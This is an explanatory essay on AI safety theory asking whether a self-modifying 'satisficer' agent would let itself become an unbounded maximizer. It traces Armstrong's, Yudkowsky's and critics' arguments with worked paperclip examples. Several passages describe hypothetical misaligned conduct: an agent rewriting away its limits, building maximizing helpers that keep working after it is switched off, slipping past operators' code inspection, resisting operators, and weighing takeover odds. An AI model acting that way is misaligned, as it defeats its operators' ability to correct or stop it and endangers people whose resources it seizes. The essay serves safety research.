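# Would a Satisfied Satisficer Let Itself Become a Maximizer?

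## Satisficers, thresholds and self-modification

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option good enough to reach a set threshold, while a maximizer always takes the best option available. The idea of satisficing comes from economics and psychology. Writers on AI safety adopted it in the hope that a machine that stops at "enough" would be less dangerous than one that always seeks more. But if a satisficer can rewrite itself and already expects to reach its threshold, it can accept many changes to its own design, including one that removes the limit and turns it into a maximizer. Its criterion neither requires nor forbids that change. How much this matters depends a good deal on how "enough" is defined.

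### Simon's idea

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist Herbert Simon, gave satisficing its first formal statement. Simon was criticizing the textbook "economic man", who knows every alternative open to him, works out what each would bring and takes the best. He saw no evidence that people make these calculations when a choice is at all complex. In his simplest model, a pay-off is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. If someone selling a house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, and the model does not rank one above the other.

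Simon had several replies to the obvious objection that any sensible seller would rather have the $25,000. One was that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to take or refuse each before the next arrives.

Several options may be satisfactory at once, and the two-valued pay-off gives them all the same value, so Simon added a rule that the agent takes the first satisfactory option it examines. In a house sale, the order of the offers then determines which one the seller accepts. In chess, a player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another, but Simon conceded that he could hardly predict which mate that would be, since he had no theory of the order in which players examine their moves.

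In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes a decision maker who forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to look for, searches, and stops at the first one that meets it. "I called this mode of selection satisficing," he said. The aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. Satisficing saves calculation. People satisfice, Simon wrote, "because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

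The philosopher David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a stopping rule in its own right rather than an inferior substitute for maximizing. A satisficer walking down a cafeteria line takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimizer continues until the line ends or time runs out, and then picks. Both may choose the same meal, but for different reasons and with different information. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) distinguishes the two by their targets. A maximizer's target is the single best option, and whether the agent has attained it does not affect how it values things. A satisficer's target is a range of acceptable outcomes, and getting inside that range changes what the agent does.

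### Why AI theorists took it up

Saving calculation is a minor concern in AI safety. A capable machine may be able to maximize, and the worry is what it would do if it did. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a website that explains technical ideas, gives the example of an AI whose users ask it to paint one car pink. They want it to paint the car and stop, not cover galaxies with pink cars or spend vast resources on a tiny improvement in its score.

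A related worry is that the score may be wrong. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, point out that maximization suffers from "specification gaming", in which the agent gets a high expected score in a way nobody intended, often by extreme or nonsensical actions. They instead give the agent a set of acceptable values and require only that its expected totals fall within it. The forum post *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that safety researchers should put considerably more effort into designs that do not maximize any objective function.

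Simon introduced the limit because people can only compute so much, whereas the AI theorists use it as a safety device to stop an agent from pursuing more once it has reached enough. This new purpose creates a new problem. A person who lacks the ability to maximize cannot gain it just by deciding to, but a program that could maximize, and is held back only by a few lines of its own code, might be able to delete those lines.

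### Two meanings of "enough"

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a harmless aim, the utility U of an outcome can be the number of clips made. Most actions have uncertain results, and the usual way to value them is by expected utility, written E[U]. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products.

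E[U] = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An even chance of 4 clips or 10 clips has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, and that it is the standard assumption about rational choice of means in the AI safety literature. From here on, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is at least a threshold t. It is satisfied when its present course already meets that threshold.

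There is a second way to build in a limit, and the two are easy to confuse. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a short post about satisficers on the forum LessWrong. A reader's comment under Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) set the two formulas side by side:

- min(E[U], t), a threshold on expected utility. The agent first averages over the possible outcomes and then ignores whatever the average has above t.
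- E[min(U, t)], a limit inside the utility. The agent first ignores whatever each outcome has above t and then averages.

The formulas differ only in whether they cap at the threshold before or after averaging, but they can give different answers. With a threshold of 9 clips, a coin toss for 20 clips or nothing has an average of 10, so the first formula gives 9, the highest possible value. The second formula counts the 20 clips as 9 before averaging, so the toss is worth 4.5.

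An agent that follows the first formula is a satisficer. One that maximizes the second is a bounded-utility maximizer, which still chooses the option with the highest expected utility, but its utility stops rising at a limit. Arbital illustrates both with a pink car. In one version, the AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so the utility itself is bounded. The other version keeps that utility and adds a threshold, allowing the AI to carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Schmidtz draws a similar distinction for people between satisficing, which concerns how one pursues an end, and moderation, which concerns how much one wants in the first place. Someone determined to be a millionaire by thirty can satisfice in pursuing that goal and still be immoderate.

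Simon's 1955 rule was stricter than a threshold on expected utility. It required every possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory, so a good average could not make up for a bad result. The AI literature kept his term "satisficing" but mostly applies the threshold to expected utility.

The definition of a satisficer also leaves open what the agent does when no option meets its threshold. Simon's satisficer looks for more options or lowers its aspiration level. Other versions do nothing until an acceptable option appears. An agent that strictly follows min(E[U], t) takes the best option available, because any gain in expected utility below the threshold still raises the formula's value. Gains above the threshold don't raise it, and the problem with self-modification starts there.

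### Changing one's own design

Self-modification means any change that an agent makes or permits to its own code or goal. Building a successor to take over also counts, because an agent that could not change its own code could get the same result by writing a second program and handing over the work. It is hard to say where ordinary tool-making ends and successor-building begins. Arbital mentions the thermostat, which forces part of the world toward a chosen state, and observes that an agent can add optimizing power to its surroundings in many ways without building a full successor.

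A satisficer judges a self-modification as it judges any other action, using its current goal to calculate the expected utility that would follow. The modification is acceptable if that expected utility is at or above the threshold. The kind of agent the satisficer would become matters only through its effect on expected utility.

An agent design is reflectively consistent if it would approve a successor of the same kind, and reflectively stable if it would approve only successors of the same kind. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the paperclip maximizer as an example of stability. An agent that cares only about paperclips will build only agents that care about paperclips, because a successor with another aim would make fewer paperclips. Some designs are not even reflectively consistent. On the usual analysis, an agent that uses causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only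 by what the act brings about, would replace itself with a different kind of reasoner if it could.

Yudkowsky says that "while satisficing is reflectively consistent, it's not reflectively stable". A satisficer can approve another satisficer because it expects good enough results from it, but it may approve a maximizer for the same reason.

The "may" matters because instability in this sense concerns what the agent would permit, and leaves open how often, if ever, a satisficer would convert. Instability is also relative to a particular design feature, here the cap. Research on which features survive self-modification is known as "tiling", and a property tiles when agents keep it over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some positive results for agents that maximize expected utility.

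### Nine paperclips

An example adapted from Armstrong illustrates the tie. Armstrong's satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has built 10 (0.9 × 10 = 9).

Suppose again that the threshold is 9 clips and that utility is the number of clips. The agent can stay as it is and run its small workshop, which gives it 10 clips with probability 0.95 and otherwise none. Or it can remove its cap and become an unbounded maximizer, which gives it 1,000,000 clips with probability 0.6 and otherwise none. The numbers are invented, but trying to make a million clips could plausibly fail more often than trying to make ten. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that this is because an agent that tries to take over the world arouses opposition, which may win.

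| Option | Possible results | Expected utility | Reaches 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay a satisficer | 10 clips (0.95) or none (0.05) | 9.5 | Yes |
| Become a maximizer | 1,000,000 clips (0.6) or none (0.4) | 600,000 | Yes |

Both options pass. A maximizer facing this table would convert at once, because 600,000 is more than 9.5. The satisficer's criterion does not rank the two. In the notation above, min(9.5, 9) and min(600,000, 9) both equal 9. The extra 599,990.5 expected clips count for nothing in favor of converting, and the rise in the chance of ending up with no clips at all, from 5% to 40%, counts for nothing against it. (Simon's 1955 rule would turn down both options, since either one can leave the agent with nothing.)

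The agent will still do one thing or the other, but the definition of a satisficer does not include a tie-break to settle which. The tie-break might be the order in which the agent examines its options (as in Simon's house sale), a coin toss, or a preference for whatever takes the least effort.

People disagree about what the tie implies. Armstrong considered it a hazard, arguing that becoming a maximizer is often the easiest way for a satisficer to meet its target, so the cap gives little protection. Some of his critics answered that the tie is a product of the definition, and that an agent with its limit in a different place would not face it. The indifference could also be useful. Safety researchers want agents to be corrigible, meaning that an agent does not interfere when its operators (the people authorized to change or stop it) correct it, and that it preserves this property in its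 successors. An agent that is indifferent to keeping its present design looks like a promising start. Designers could instead remove the tie by giving the agent a positive reason to keep its cap, but it might then have a reason to resist its operators too.

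## The case that a satisficer permits its own conversion

Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky both argue that the tie in the paperclip table is not an accident of the numbers, and that a satisficer which finds its present design acceptable will nearly always find a maximizer acceptable too. Armstrong first made a stronger claim, that satisficers want to convert, but by 2015 he no longer considered that the main problem.

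### Armstrong's inequality

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong compares two situations that differ only in how one agent makes its choices. Reading the bar as "given that", the claim is:

E[U | the agent is a U-maximizer] ≥ E[U | the agent is a U-satisficer]

The supporting argument is that a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes one with lower expected U. An earlier wording of the post used the reverse argument that if satisficing produced more U, a maximizer would turn itself into a satisficer.

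For a satisfied satisficer with threshold t, this gives a chain:

t ≤ E[U | stay a satisficer] ≤ E[U | become a maximizer]

The first step holds because the agent is satisfied, and the second is Armstrong's inequality. So whenever the present design passes the test, the maximizer does too. This holds even though the agent places no value on the extra utility.

One reader doubted the inequality because a cautious strategy can be better than a bold one. Armstrong agreed that a satisficer can be more risk-averse, but said this makes it worse at maximizing expected utility, and the reader accepted that. The inequality compares averages, so it can hold even when conversion makes total failure more likely, as in the paperclip table.

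Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. Penalties for what the agent does are not enough, because a maximizer takes them into account. If seizing factories would start a war that it would probably lose, a maximizer makes modest requests instead when those have higher expected utility. But suppose that operators inspect the code of the agent in the paperclip table and, if they find a maximizer, shut it down before it makes any clips. If they detect a maximizer with probability p, converting has an expected utility of 600,000 × (1 − p), which drops below 9 only when p is above 0.999985. As long as utility keeps rising with every clip, even very good inspection leaves conversion acceptable.

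The comparison also assumes that the two versions of the agent know the same things and calculate equally well. Arbital's *Other-izing* page points out that a realistic agent, with limited computing power, cannot work out the expected utility of every possible action. The satisficer would therefore become a program that tries to maximize, and if it did this badly, it could do worse than a competent satisficer. But the satisficer would have grounds to reject the conversion only if the new program did badly enough to miss the threshold, and designers who want a modest agent will set the threshold low.

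Another reader objected that an agent may want enough of several things, and that maximizing one could ruin its chances with the others. One reply was to combine the targets. If the agent needs expected U₁ above N₁ and expected U₂ above N₂, let U₃ be the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂, and require E[U₃] to be above 0. This is stricter than the original pair of targets. A coin toss between 20 clips with no staples and 20 staples with no clips averages 10 of each, which meets a target of 9 for each, but U₃ is −9 either way. The argument still holds, because an agent that gets E[U₃] above 0 has met both original targets. A maximizer of U₃ can therefore be an acceptable successor even where a maximizer of clips alone is not.

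### From easy to likely

So far the argument makes conversion only acceptable to the satisficer, and Armstrong's next step is meant to make it probable. A satisficer with a strategy S that would reach its target can carry out S itself, or turn itself into a maximizer and leave S to the maximizer. If S is complicated and the rewriting is simple, as Armstrong expects for an agent that can improve itself, rewriting is "the easier way to go". Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are "as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers" unless the designers have written exceedingly good rules against every variant of this move.

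This step needs an assumption that is not part of the definition of a satisficer. An agent that accepts any option with expected utility of at least t does not favor easier options. Ease matters if the designers have added a preference for low effort, or if the agent examines its options one at a time and the easy ones come up early. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raised the second possibility, and accepted Armstrong's conclusion if easier options come first and self-transformation is easy.

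Conversion may not be easy. Changing the criterion might take one line of code, but the rewritten agent still has to carry out S or something better, and finding the best strategy takes more calculation than finding an adequate one. Simon proposed satisficing for this reason.

### When staying a satisficer falls short

Armstrong's title conflates two situations. An agent whose present design leaves it below the threshold can have a reason to become a maximizer, whereas an agent already above the threshold is permitted to become one but has no reason to.

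One reader asked why an agent with high enough expected utility as a satisficer wouldn't be satisfied to remain one. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would in itself meet the requirement, while staying might not, because an agent content simply to remain a satisficer would never get anything done. This treats staying as idleness. The agent in the paperclip table stays a satisficer by running its workshop, and its 9.5 expected clips come from that work. (There is a real trap nearby. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the procrastination paradox: agents that trust their future selves without reason put tasks off forever, because they can always do them later.)

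Even below the threshold, a satisficer does not automatically have a reason to convert. An agent that follows min(E[U], t) takes the best option it can find when it is below t, so it already seems to choose as a maximizer would. Another reader asked why such an agent would ever need to rewrite itself, and a commenter called BruceyB answered with an admittedly contrived example about a game show.

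Sally the Satisficer has a threshold of 9 paperclips. The show opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 clips, and if she turns those down, 10. Sally knows before the toss that if she wins, she will take the 9 clips because they meet her threshold. If she were a maximizer, she would turn them down and take the 10.

| Sally's choice before the toss | Clips if she loses | Clips if she wins | Expected utility |
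|---|---|---|---|
| Stay a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Become a maximizer | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Sally strictly prefers to convert because converting reaches 9, while remaining a satisficer falls short. If she remains one, she will settle too soon after a win. She needs 10 clips from a win to offset getting only 8 from a loss, but once she has won, she has no reason to make up for a possible loss.

A satisficer could also refuse the 9 clips, since refusing leads to 10, which is also acceptable. BruceyB assumes that Sally takes the first adequate offer, like Simon's house seller, but the example works without that assumption. If she takes the 9 clips with probability q, her expected utility before the toss is 9 − q/2, which is below the threshold unless she is certain to refuse.

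The example works less well as an argument for maximizing in particular, because Sally only has reason to get rid of her willingness to settle for 9 after a win. She could do that by raising her threshold to 10 or adopting a rule to refuse the first prize. Either change brings her expected utility to 9, and by her criterion neither is worse than becoming a maximizer. Armstrong, however, added a note to the post describing the example as one in which rewriting itself as a maximizer is the satisficer's "only good strategy".

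A later commenter objected that the example mixes two definitions. An agent with a threshold on expected utility would value the game at 9 and be content unless it lost the toss. An agent with a bounded utility would value 9 clips and 10 equally. Neither would need to rewrite itself, and Sally appears to need to only because she is the first kind of agent before the toss and the second kind afterward.

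The commenter is right about the bounded agent. If clips beyond 9 have no value, the game is worth 8.5 whether or not Sally converts. But the game is worth 9 to an agent with a threshold on expected utility only if that agent will refuse the first prize, and an agent that applies its threshold afresh at each decision can't be sure it will refuse. Sally can have her problem even if she applies the same rule throughout, because she averages over both outcomes before the toss and knows how the coin landed after it.

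Sally would avoid this problem if she chose whole policies instead of single moves. Under updateless decision theory, as *Embedded Agency* describes it, an agent chooses its reactions to all possible observations from a state of ignorance. An updateless Sally adopts the policy worth 9, which is to refuse the first prize if she wins, and follows it, so she has nothing to rewrite. Armstrong drew the more pessimistic conclusion that an updateless satisficer would often behave like a maximizer already. It does in this game, because only the best policy reaches 9. With a threshold of 8.5, both policies would pass and, as one reader noted, the agent's original tie-break could still settle the choice.

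Choosing whole policies takes a lot of computation. An agent choosing between two actions has only two options to compare, but if it must decide in advance how to react to each of twenty possible observations, it has 2²⁰ policies to compare, more than a million. Armstrong suggested that an updateless satisficer with limited computing power might make itself a maximizer as a precaution, because it is unsure it can work out all the right reactions in advance.

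Cases like Sally's bear on a disagreement between Armstrong and Yudkowsky. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong denies that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer to become a maximizer. Yudkowsky accepts that they are consistent and denies only that they are stable. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as a successor of the same kind. For example, Sally would reject a satisficer with a threshold of 9 as her successor but accept one with a threshold of 10.

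### When staying is good enough

An agent with a modest target and plenty of ability will often be above its threshold, where its criterion gives it no reason for or against becoming a maximizer, and so permits the change. Armstrong derived this result in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) by modeling a satisficer as an agent that maximizes g(E[U]), where g(x) is 0 when x is below the threshold c and 1 when x is c or more.

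Suppose a maximizer compares two policies, p and q, and picks p because E[U | p] > E[U | q]. The function g never falls as its input rises, so

g(E[U | p]) ≥ g(E[U | q])

and a satisficer may pick p as well. The same holds for any pair of policies, so the satisficer can make every choice that a maximizer would make without breaking its own rule.

A satisficer may make choices that a maximizer may not. If c is 9, then g assigns 1 to an expected utility of 9.5 and also to one of 600,000, so a satisficer may take the option worth 9.5 even when the other is available. Armstrong attributes the asymmetry to the change from "greater than" to "at least", which makes maximizing compatible with satisficing "but not the opposite".

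The derivation also shows that the original hope for satisficers failed because their criterion allows extreme plans, even though it doesn't require them. The result depends on g never falling, and Armstrong's post later covers agents for which it does fall.

### One button

Between these two arguments, in March 2015, Armstrong restated the problem in a LessWrong post tagged *Satisficer*, writing that the real trouble with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined. The definition of a satisficer doesn't say that it does only the minimum required to reach its goal, though people imagine an agent that does.

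Armstrong's example is an agent that needs an expected utility of at least 0.5. Its utility is the square of the number of paperclips it builds, so one clip is worth 1. Within one minute it can press a button that makes one clip. Pressing the button is therefore enough, and so is any plan with at least an even chance of ending in a press.

The agent could turn itself into a maximizer of its own utility, which would also press the button. It could also become a maximizer of something else. For almost any goal v, a v-maximizer will generally press the button if doing so helps v even slightly, and a maximizer of −v will if it hurts v. The agent could also send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction first. Or it could rewrite itself as a program that only presses the button. All of these options meet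 its criterion, and Armstrong concludes that designers must deliberately build in any restraint they want.

This result is worse than the one from 2011 because the successor can have nearly any goal, provided that it presses the button first, whereas the 2011 inequality concerned a successor with the satisficer's own goal. But it is also milder, because the maximizer is now only one of an enormous number of acceptable successors, including the harmless button-presser.

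### Yudkowsky's other-izer problem

Yudkowsky starts by asking what an agent with limited computing power should do instead of maximizing, which Arbital calls the "other-izer" problem. A solution would be a decision rule that is reflectively stable and that a real machine could follow.

Satisficing is practical enough, but one of Yudkowsky's two complaints about it is that it allows waste. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the agent has a policy worth 0.98. The agent could follow a worthless policy instead with a probability of about 3% and still meet the threshold in expectation. Yudkowsky thinks people would be fairly disturbed to see an otherwise well-designed AI do this.

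The other complaint is that satisficing is not reflectively stable. Even if an engineer shows that a satisficer behaves safely, there is "no guarantee that the 'satisficing' property would stick around", so the safety analysis may no longer apply to the running system.

Yudkowsky also considers a "meliorizer", which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. It can approve another meliorizer, but if becoming a maximizer has higher expected utility than staying as it is, it has a positive reason to convert. A satisfied satisficer lacks that reason. *Embedded Agency* reports that satisficers are also among the few designs for which researchers have mathematical results on trusting a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. Those results do not make a satisficer reject a maximizer.

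### Maximizers outside the agent

One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that banning a satisficer from changing its own code would not stop it from building a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* says that to an agent that is part of the world, even its future self is part of the environment.

Tim Tyler described a version of this problem two years before Armstrong's post. His *Stopping Superintelligence* (2009) asks how to build a machine that does not object when people switch it off. One difficulty is deciding where the machine ends. It may have built other machines and hired contractors, so its operators could switch it off and find "an army of its minions and hired help" still at work. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Tyler argued that building a maximizing helper to gather resources is fairly often a simple and effective way for a satisficer to get enough, and that the helper may continue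 unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied.

Tyler thought engineers could deal with most of this by making the machine treat the helpers it builds as part of its own body, ensure they are switched off with it, and keep track of its contractors and tell them to stop. That requires the machine to recognize everything it has started. In the 2011 discussion, a reply to another reader described coding a rule against unleashing or becoming a maximizer as "very tricky".

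Yudkowsky applies the argument to steps within the agent's own reasoning. Many of these steps involve ranking candidates and choosing one, and Arbital notes that taking the highest-ranked candidate is often just as easy as taking a random one from near the top. A satisficer might therefore add a maximizing step to its reasoning without anything that looks like a full conversion. Such a step is harmless when the candidates are thirty delivery routes, but less so when they are strategies for getting money or influence. Few useful machines would meet the conditions that Yudkowsky says are needed to guarantee that a satisficer's behavior stays mild: all its thinking must run on fixed, known procedures that satisfice, and it must build nothing in its surroundings more complicated than a pocket calculator.

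Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares repeat the argument for a general audience in *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask the reader to imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hand over all the work. A person who hates effort has a motive to do that. But they think that even an AI with no dislike of effort, which did whatever got the job done and then stopped, would likely find building the harder worker just as easy as doing the job itself, once it was smart enough. In their view, it also wouldn't mind "curing" its own laziness if there were a sufficiently lazy way to do it.

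### Permission and prediction

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that replacing itself with a maximizer is "probably a satisficing solution" for a self-modifying satisficer, meaning that this option probably passes the satisficer's test. Armstrong's 2011 conclusion that satisficers are as likely to be as dangerous as maximizers is about what satisficers will do, and neither the inequality nor the step function supports it. If anything, the 2015 button example counts against it, because a criterion that accepts nearly everything gives no reason to expect a maximizer rather than a button-presser. Counting the acceptable options would not give a probability either, since the agent need not pick among them at random.

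Because a satisficer is permitted to become a maximizer, its designer cannot rely on the threshold alone to keep it modest. Conversion is also mostly one-way, since a maximizer will not change back if satisficing would lower its expected utility. Suppose that a satisficer redesigns itself regularly and has a 1% chance of choosing a maximizer each time. After a hundred redesigns, the chance that it has become one is about 63%. The 1% is invented, and a suitable tie-break could make the chance zero for any number of redesigns.

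Evidence from existing systems is hard to apply here. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, a LessWrong discussion from February 2026, the person who began the thread observes that current AI models stop when a task is done, and that the idea of a model becoming a maximizer to minimize uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far". Another participant answers that models stop mostly because their capabilities are limited, and that more capable models with the same values would maximize. Both are discussing an agent that has a reason to convert, which is to be surer of success. A satisfied satisficer has no such reason, so it could fail to convert on any number of occasions and still have been free to convert on each of them.

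## The case that the problem lies in the definition

The tie in the paperclip table depends on Armstrong putting the limit in the agent's decision rule rather than in its utility function. The agent values the millionth paperclip as much as the first, but a separate rule lets it accept any plan that is good enough. Several readers thought this was the mistake. They argued that if an agent is content with 9 paperclips, its utility should stop rising at 9.

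### A limit from outside

One critic argued in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a utility function by definition contains an agent's full ranking of outcomes, so being satisfied has to be part of it. In the critic's view, an agent that values clips without limit is already a maximizer and will ignore any rule outside its utility function if it can. The critic compared this to modeling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and can exempt himself from the law whenever he wants. If such a man steals, we learn nothing about honesty. On this view, Armstrong's result is "tautological" because Armstrong gave the satisficer a maximizer's goal and then found that it wanted to be a maximizer.

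The analogy overstates the temptation, though. The man in the story gains by suspending the law, but a satisfied satisficer decides by min(E[U], t), which doesn't rise when the agent drops its limit. The number of clips affects the agent's decisions only through this criterion. The objection is still right that such an agent also loses nothing by deleting its limit.

Another commenter had a better reason to doubt that a threshold on expected utility captures contentment. Suppose a plan has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ clips and otherwise makes none. It makes 10 clips on average, so a satisficer with a threshold of 9 accepts it, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. A bounded agent, which maximizes E[min(U, 9)], values the same plan at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would much rather make 9 clips. Most people who say that 9 clips are enough would make the same choice.

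One reader suggested repairing the threshold version by having a satisficer prefer 20 clips for certain to a 90% chance of an astronomical number, because it can then count on staying satisfied. The reply was that a satisficer has no motive to stay satisfied, and that giving it one backfires. An agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold can blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it gets there, so that no new information can lower the estimate.

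The objection came up again in 2015, when Armstrong wrote that a satisficer's behavior is undefined. One reader took a satisficer to be an agent whose utility for a thing levels off, and thought it made no sense to speak of not wanting more utility, since utility already measures what the agent wants. Another asked why Armstrong's button-pressing agent would turn the universe into cream cheese unless it got some utility from doing so. This reader pointed out that a worker paid by the paperclip can weigh the extra pay against a night at the pub. But that worker cares about something besides paperclips. An agent that cares only about paperclips neither gains nor loses anything by making the cream cheese, so it has no reason either to do so or to refrain.

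### The paperclip table with a bounded utility

Suppose the agent in the paperclip table maximizes E[min(U, 9)]. Ten clips and a million clips then both count as 9. In the last row of the table below, the maximizer is more reliable than in the original example.

| Option | Chance of at least 9 clips | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present design | 0.95 | 8.55 |
| Become an unbounded maximizer | 0.6 | 5.4 |
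| Become a more reliable unbounded maximizer | 0.99 | 8.91 |

The two options no longer tie. The agent rejects conversion when the maximizer is 60% reliable and chooses it when the maximizer is 99% reliable. Its choice changes at 95%, the reliability of the agent's own workshop. Replacing the million clips with a billion would make no difference, because the agent compares only the chances of reaching the limit.

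Two recent safety proposals depend on the same comparison. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, with a utility that approaches a ceiling:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose such an AI puts its chance of taking over the universe at 50%, and the chance that humans will pay it a promised x dollars for cooperating at 51%. Controlling the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1, so the AI cooperates if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5. A payment of about $394 is enough, but if the AI's chance of taking over were 52%, no payment would be, because even an infinite one would have an expected utility of only 0.51. The proposal acknowledges that an AI sufficiently sure of success would rebel, and is mainly intended for making deals with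 earlier and weaker AIs.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) reaches nearly the same condition. If developers reliably give an AI the things it wants that are easy to provide, such as a high score on each task, those wants give it a reason to seize control only when it is more confident that it would succeed than that the developers will keep satisfying them. Redwood Research does not expect this to hold for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

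A bounded utility does protect itself in one respect. If V stands for min(U, 9), the reasoning behind Armstrong's inequality gives:

E[V | remain a V-maximizer] ≥ E[V | become a U-maximizer]

This needs the same assumptions as Armstrong's version. An unbounded maximizer would give up 9 certain clips for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million, an average of 1,000. The bounded agent values that gamble at only 0.009, so it has a reason not to hand its decisions to an agent that would take the gamble. *Risk-Averse AIs* likewise argues that its recommended preferences would survive an AI's reflection on them. These preferences may look unwise to people, but they are coherent, so no series of trades that the AI would accept one by one can leave it worse off overall.

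Yet in the table, the bounded agent converts when the maximizer is 99% reliable. It does so only because the example confines the unconverted agent to its small workshop. If the agent could carry out the million-clip plan itself, it would do so and score the same 8.91, with its utility still capped at 9. It would not need to rewrite any code, but that would not help anyone whose factory it took. So a limit inside the utility does more to preserve the agent's goal than to restrain how the agent pursues it.

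### One more decimal place

Armstrong anticipated this problem in the opening paragraph of the 2011 post, where he mentions that an agent with a bounded utility might "obsessively count" the clips it already has. Yudkowsky makes the same point on Arbital with the bounded version of the pink-car AI. It ranks a 0.9999 chance of a pink car above a 0.999 chance, so it will prefer to turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars if doing so makes success even slightly more likely.

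For the paperclip agent, going from a 0.999 chance of 9 clips to a 0.9999 chance is worth 9 × 0.0009 = 0.0081 clips. Each further decimal place is worth a tenth as much as the last. The gains never reach zero, and an agent with no other concerns has nothing to weigh against them. Yudkowsky points out that if every prospect the agent could settle for has a better alternative that takes one more erg of energy, the agent will use up all the energy in the universe.

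Checking is only part of the problem. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, then build defenses so that nobody could ever paint it blue. They argue that an AI with many goals is even harder to satisfy. People can easily get enough oxygen, but their desires as a whole are insatiable because they also want to improve the world. Likewise, an AI will keep working if it has even one goal that it can never be sure it has achieved.

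How dangerous this is depends on whether drastic measures would raise the probability of success. An agent that seizes half the world's computers to recount 9 paperclips may provoke people into stopping it. After a few thousand recounts, their intervention is a bigger risk to the clips than a miscount. The original paperclip table, where the ambitious course is only 60% reliable, describes an agent in this position. But the risk restrains the agent only while people can stop it, and only from actions they would notice.

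A deadline also helps. If the agent cares only about whether 9 clips exist at noon today, nothing it does after noon can affect the result, and it has little time for vast projects before then. An agent that wants the clips to exist forever has no such deadline.

If both courses are certain to reach the limit, the tie comes back. A workshop sure to make 10 clips and a maximizer sure to make a million both score 9, and the bounded agent is then as indifferent as Armstrong's satisficer. An agent that always leaves room for error would never be in exactly this situation, but a real program might get there by rounding. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a program that computes a success probability of 1 − 10⁻²⁰ stores it as 1. (Its programmers could avoid this by having it store the chance of failure instead, since 10⁻²⁰ is easy to represent.)

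### Is the dispute only verbal?

Armstrong defended the original model, in which utility represented what the agent would ideally like and the threshold represented what it would settle for. Satisficing ordinarily means being content with an outcome even though one might prefer a better one. Simon's house seller, who would have been happier with a higher offer, fits that description. The critic's agent is closer to Schmidtz's moderate person, who doesn't want more.

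Armstrong also pointed out that the post's claim was that satisficers would turn into maximizers, while the critic was objecting that any satisficer should already be one. Both sides accepted that satisficers tend to become maximizers under one definition and are maximizers from the start under the other, so Armstrong concluded that they were having "a linguistic debate", and the critic agreed.

They may have settled too quickly. The utility that the critic had proposed was 9 if the expected number of clips is at least 9, and otherwise the expected number itself. Armstrong called this a bounded utility, but as written it is min(E[U], 9), the satisficer's own formula. It leaves the paperclip table tied, and the critic said as much, describing the agent as indifferent between the two designs. So it isn't enough to put contentment inside something called a utility function. To break the tie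 in the original table, the limit has to apply to each outcome before the agent averages. (The critic also suggested a utility that drops again above the target, which works differently.)

The shape of the limit also matters. Toward the end of the exchange, the critic distinguished a utility with a cutoff from one that keeps rising toward a ceiling, such as clips/(clips + 1). With the rising utility, staying in the workshop is worth 0.95 × 10/11, or about 0.864, so the agent converts once the maximizer is more than about 86% reliable, rather than the 95% required with a cutoff. If both courses are certain to succeed, a cutoff produces a tie, but the agent with the rising utility converts because a million clips are worth 0.999999 and ten are worth only about 0.909. The 2015 reader's flattening utility has the same effect unless it becomes completely flat.

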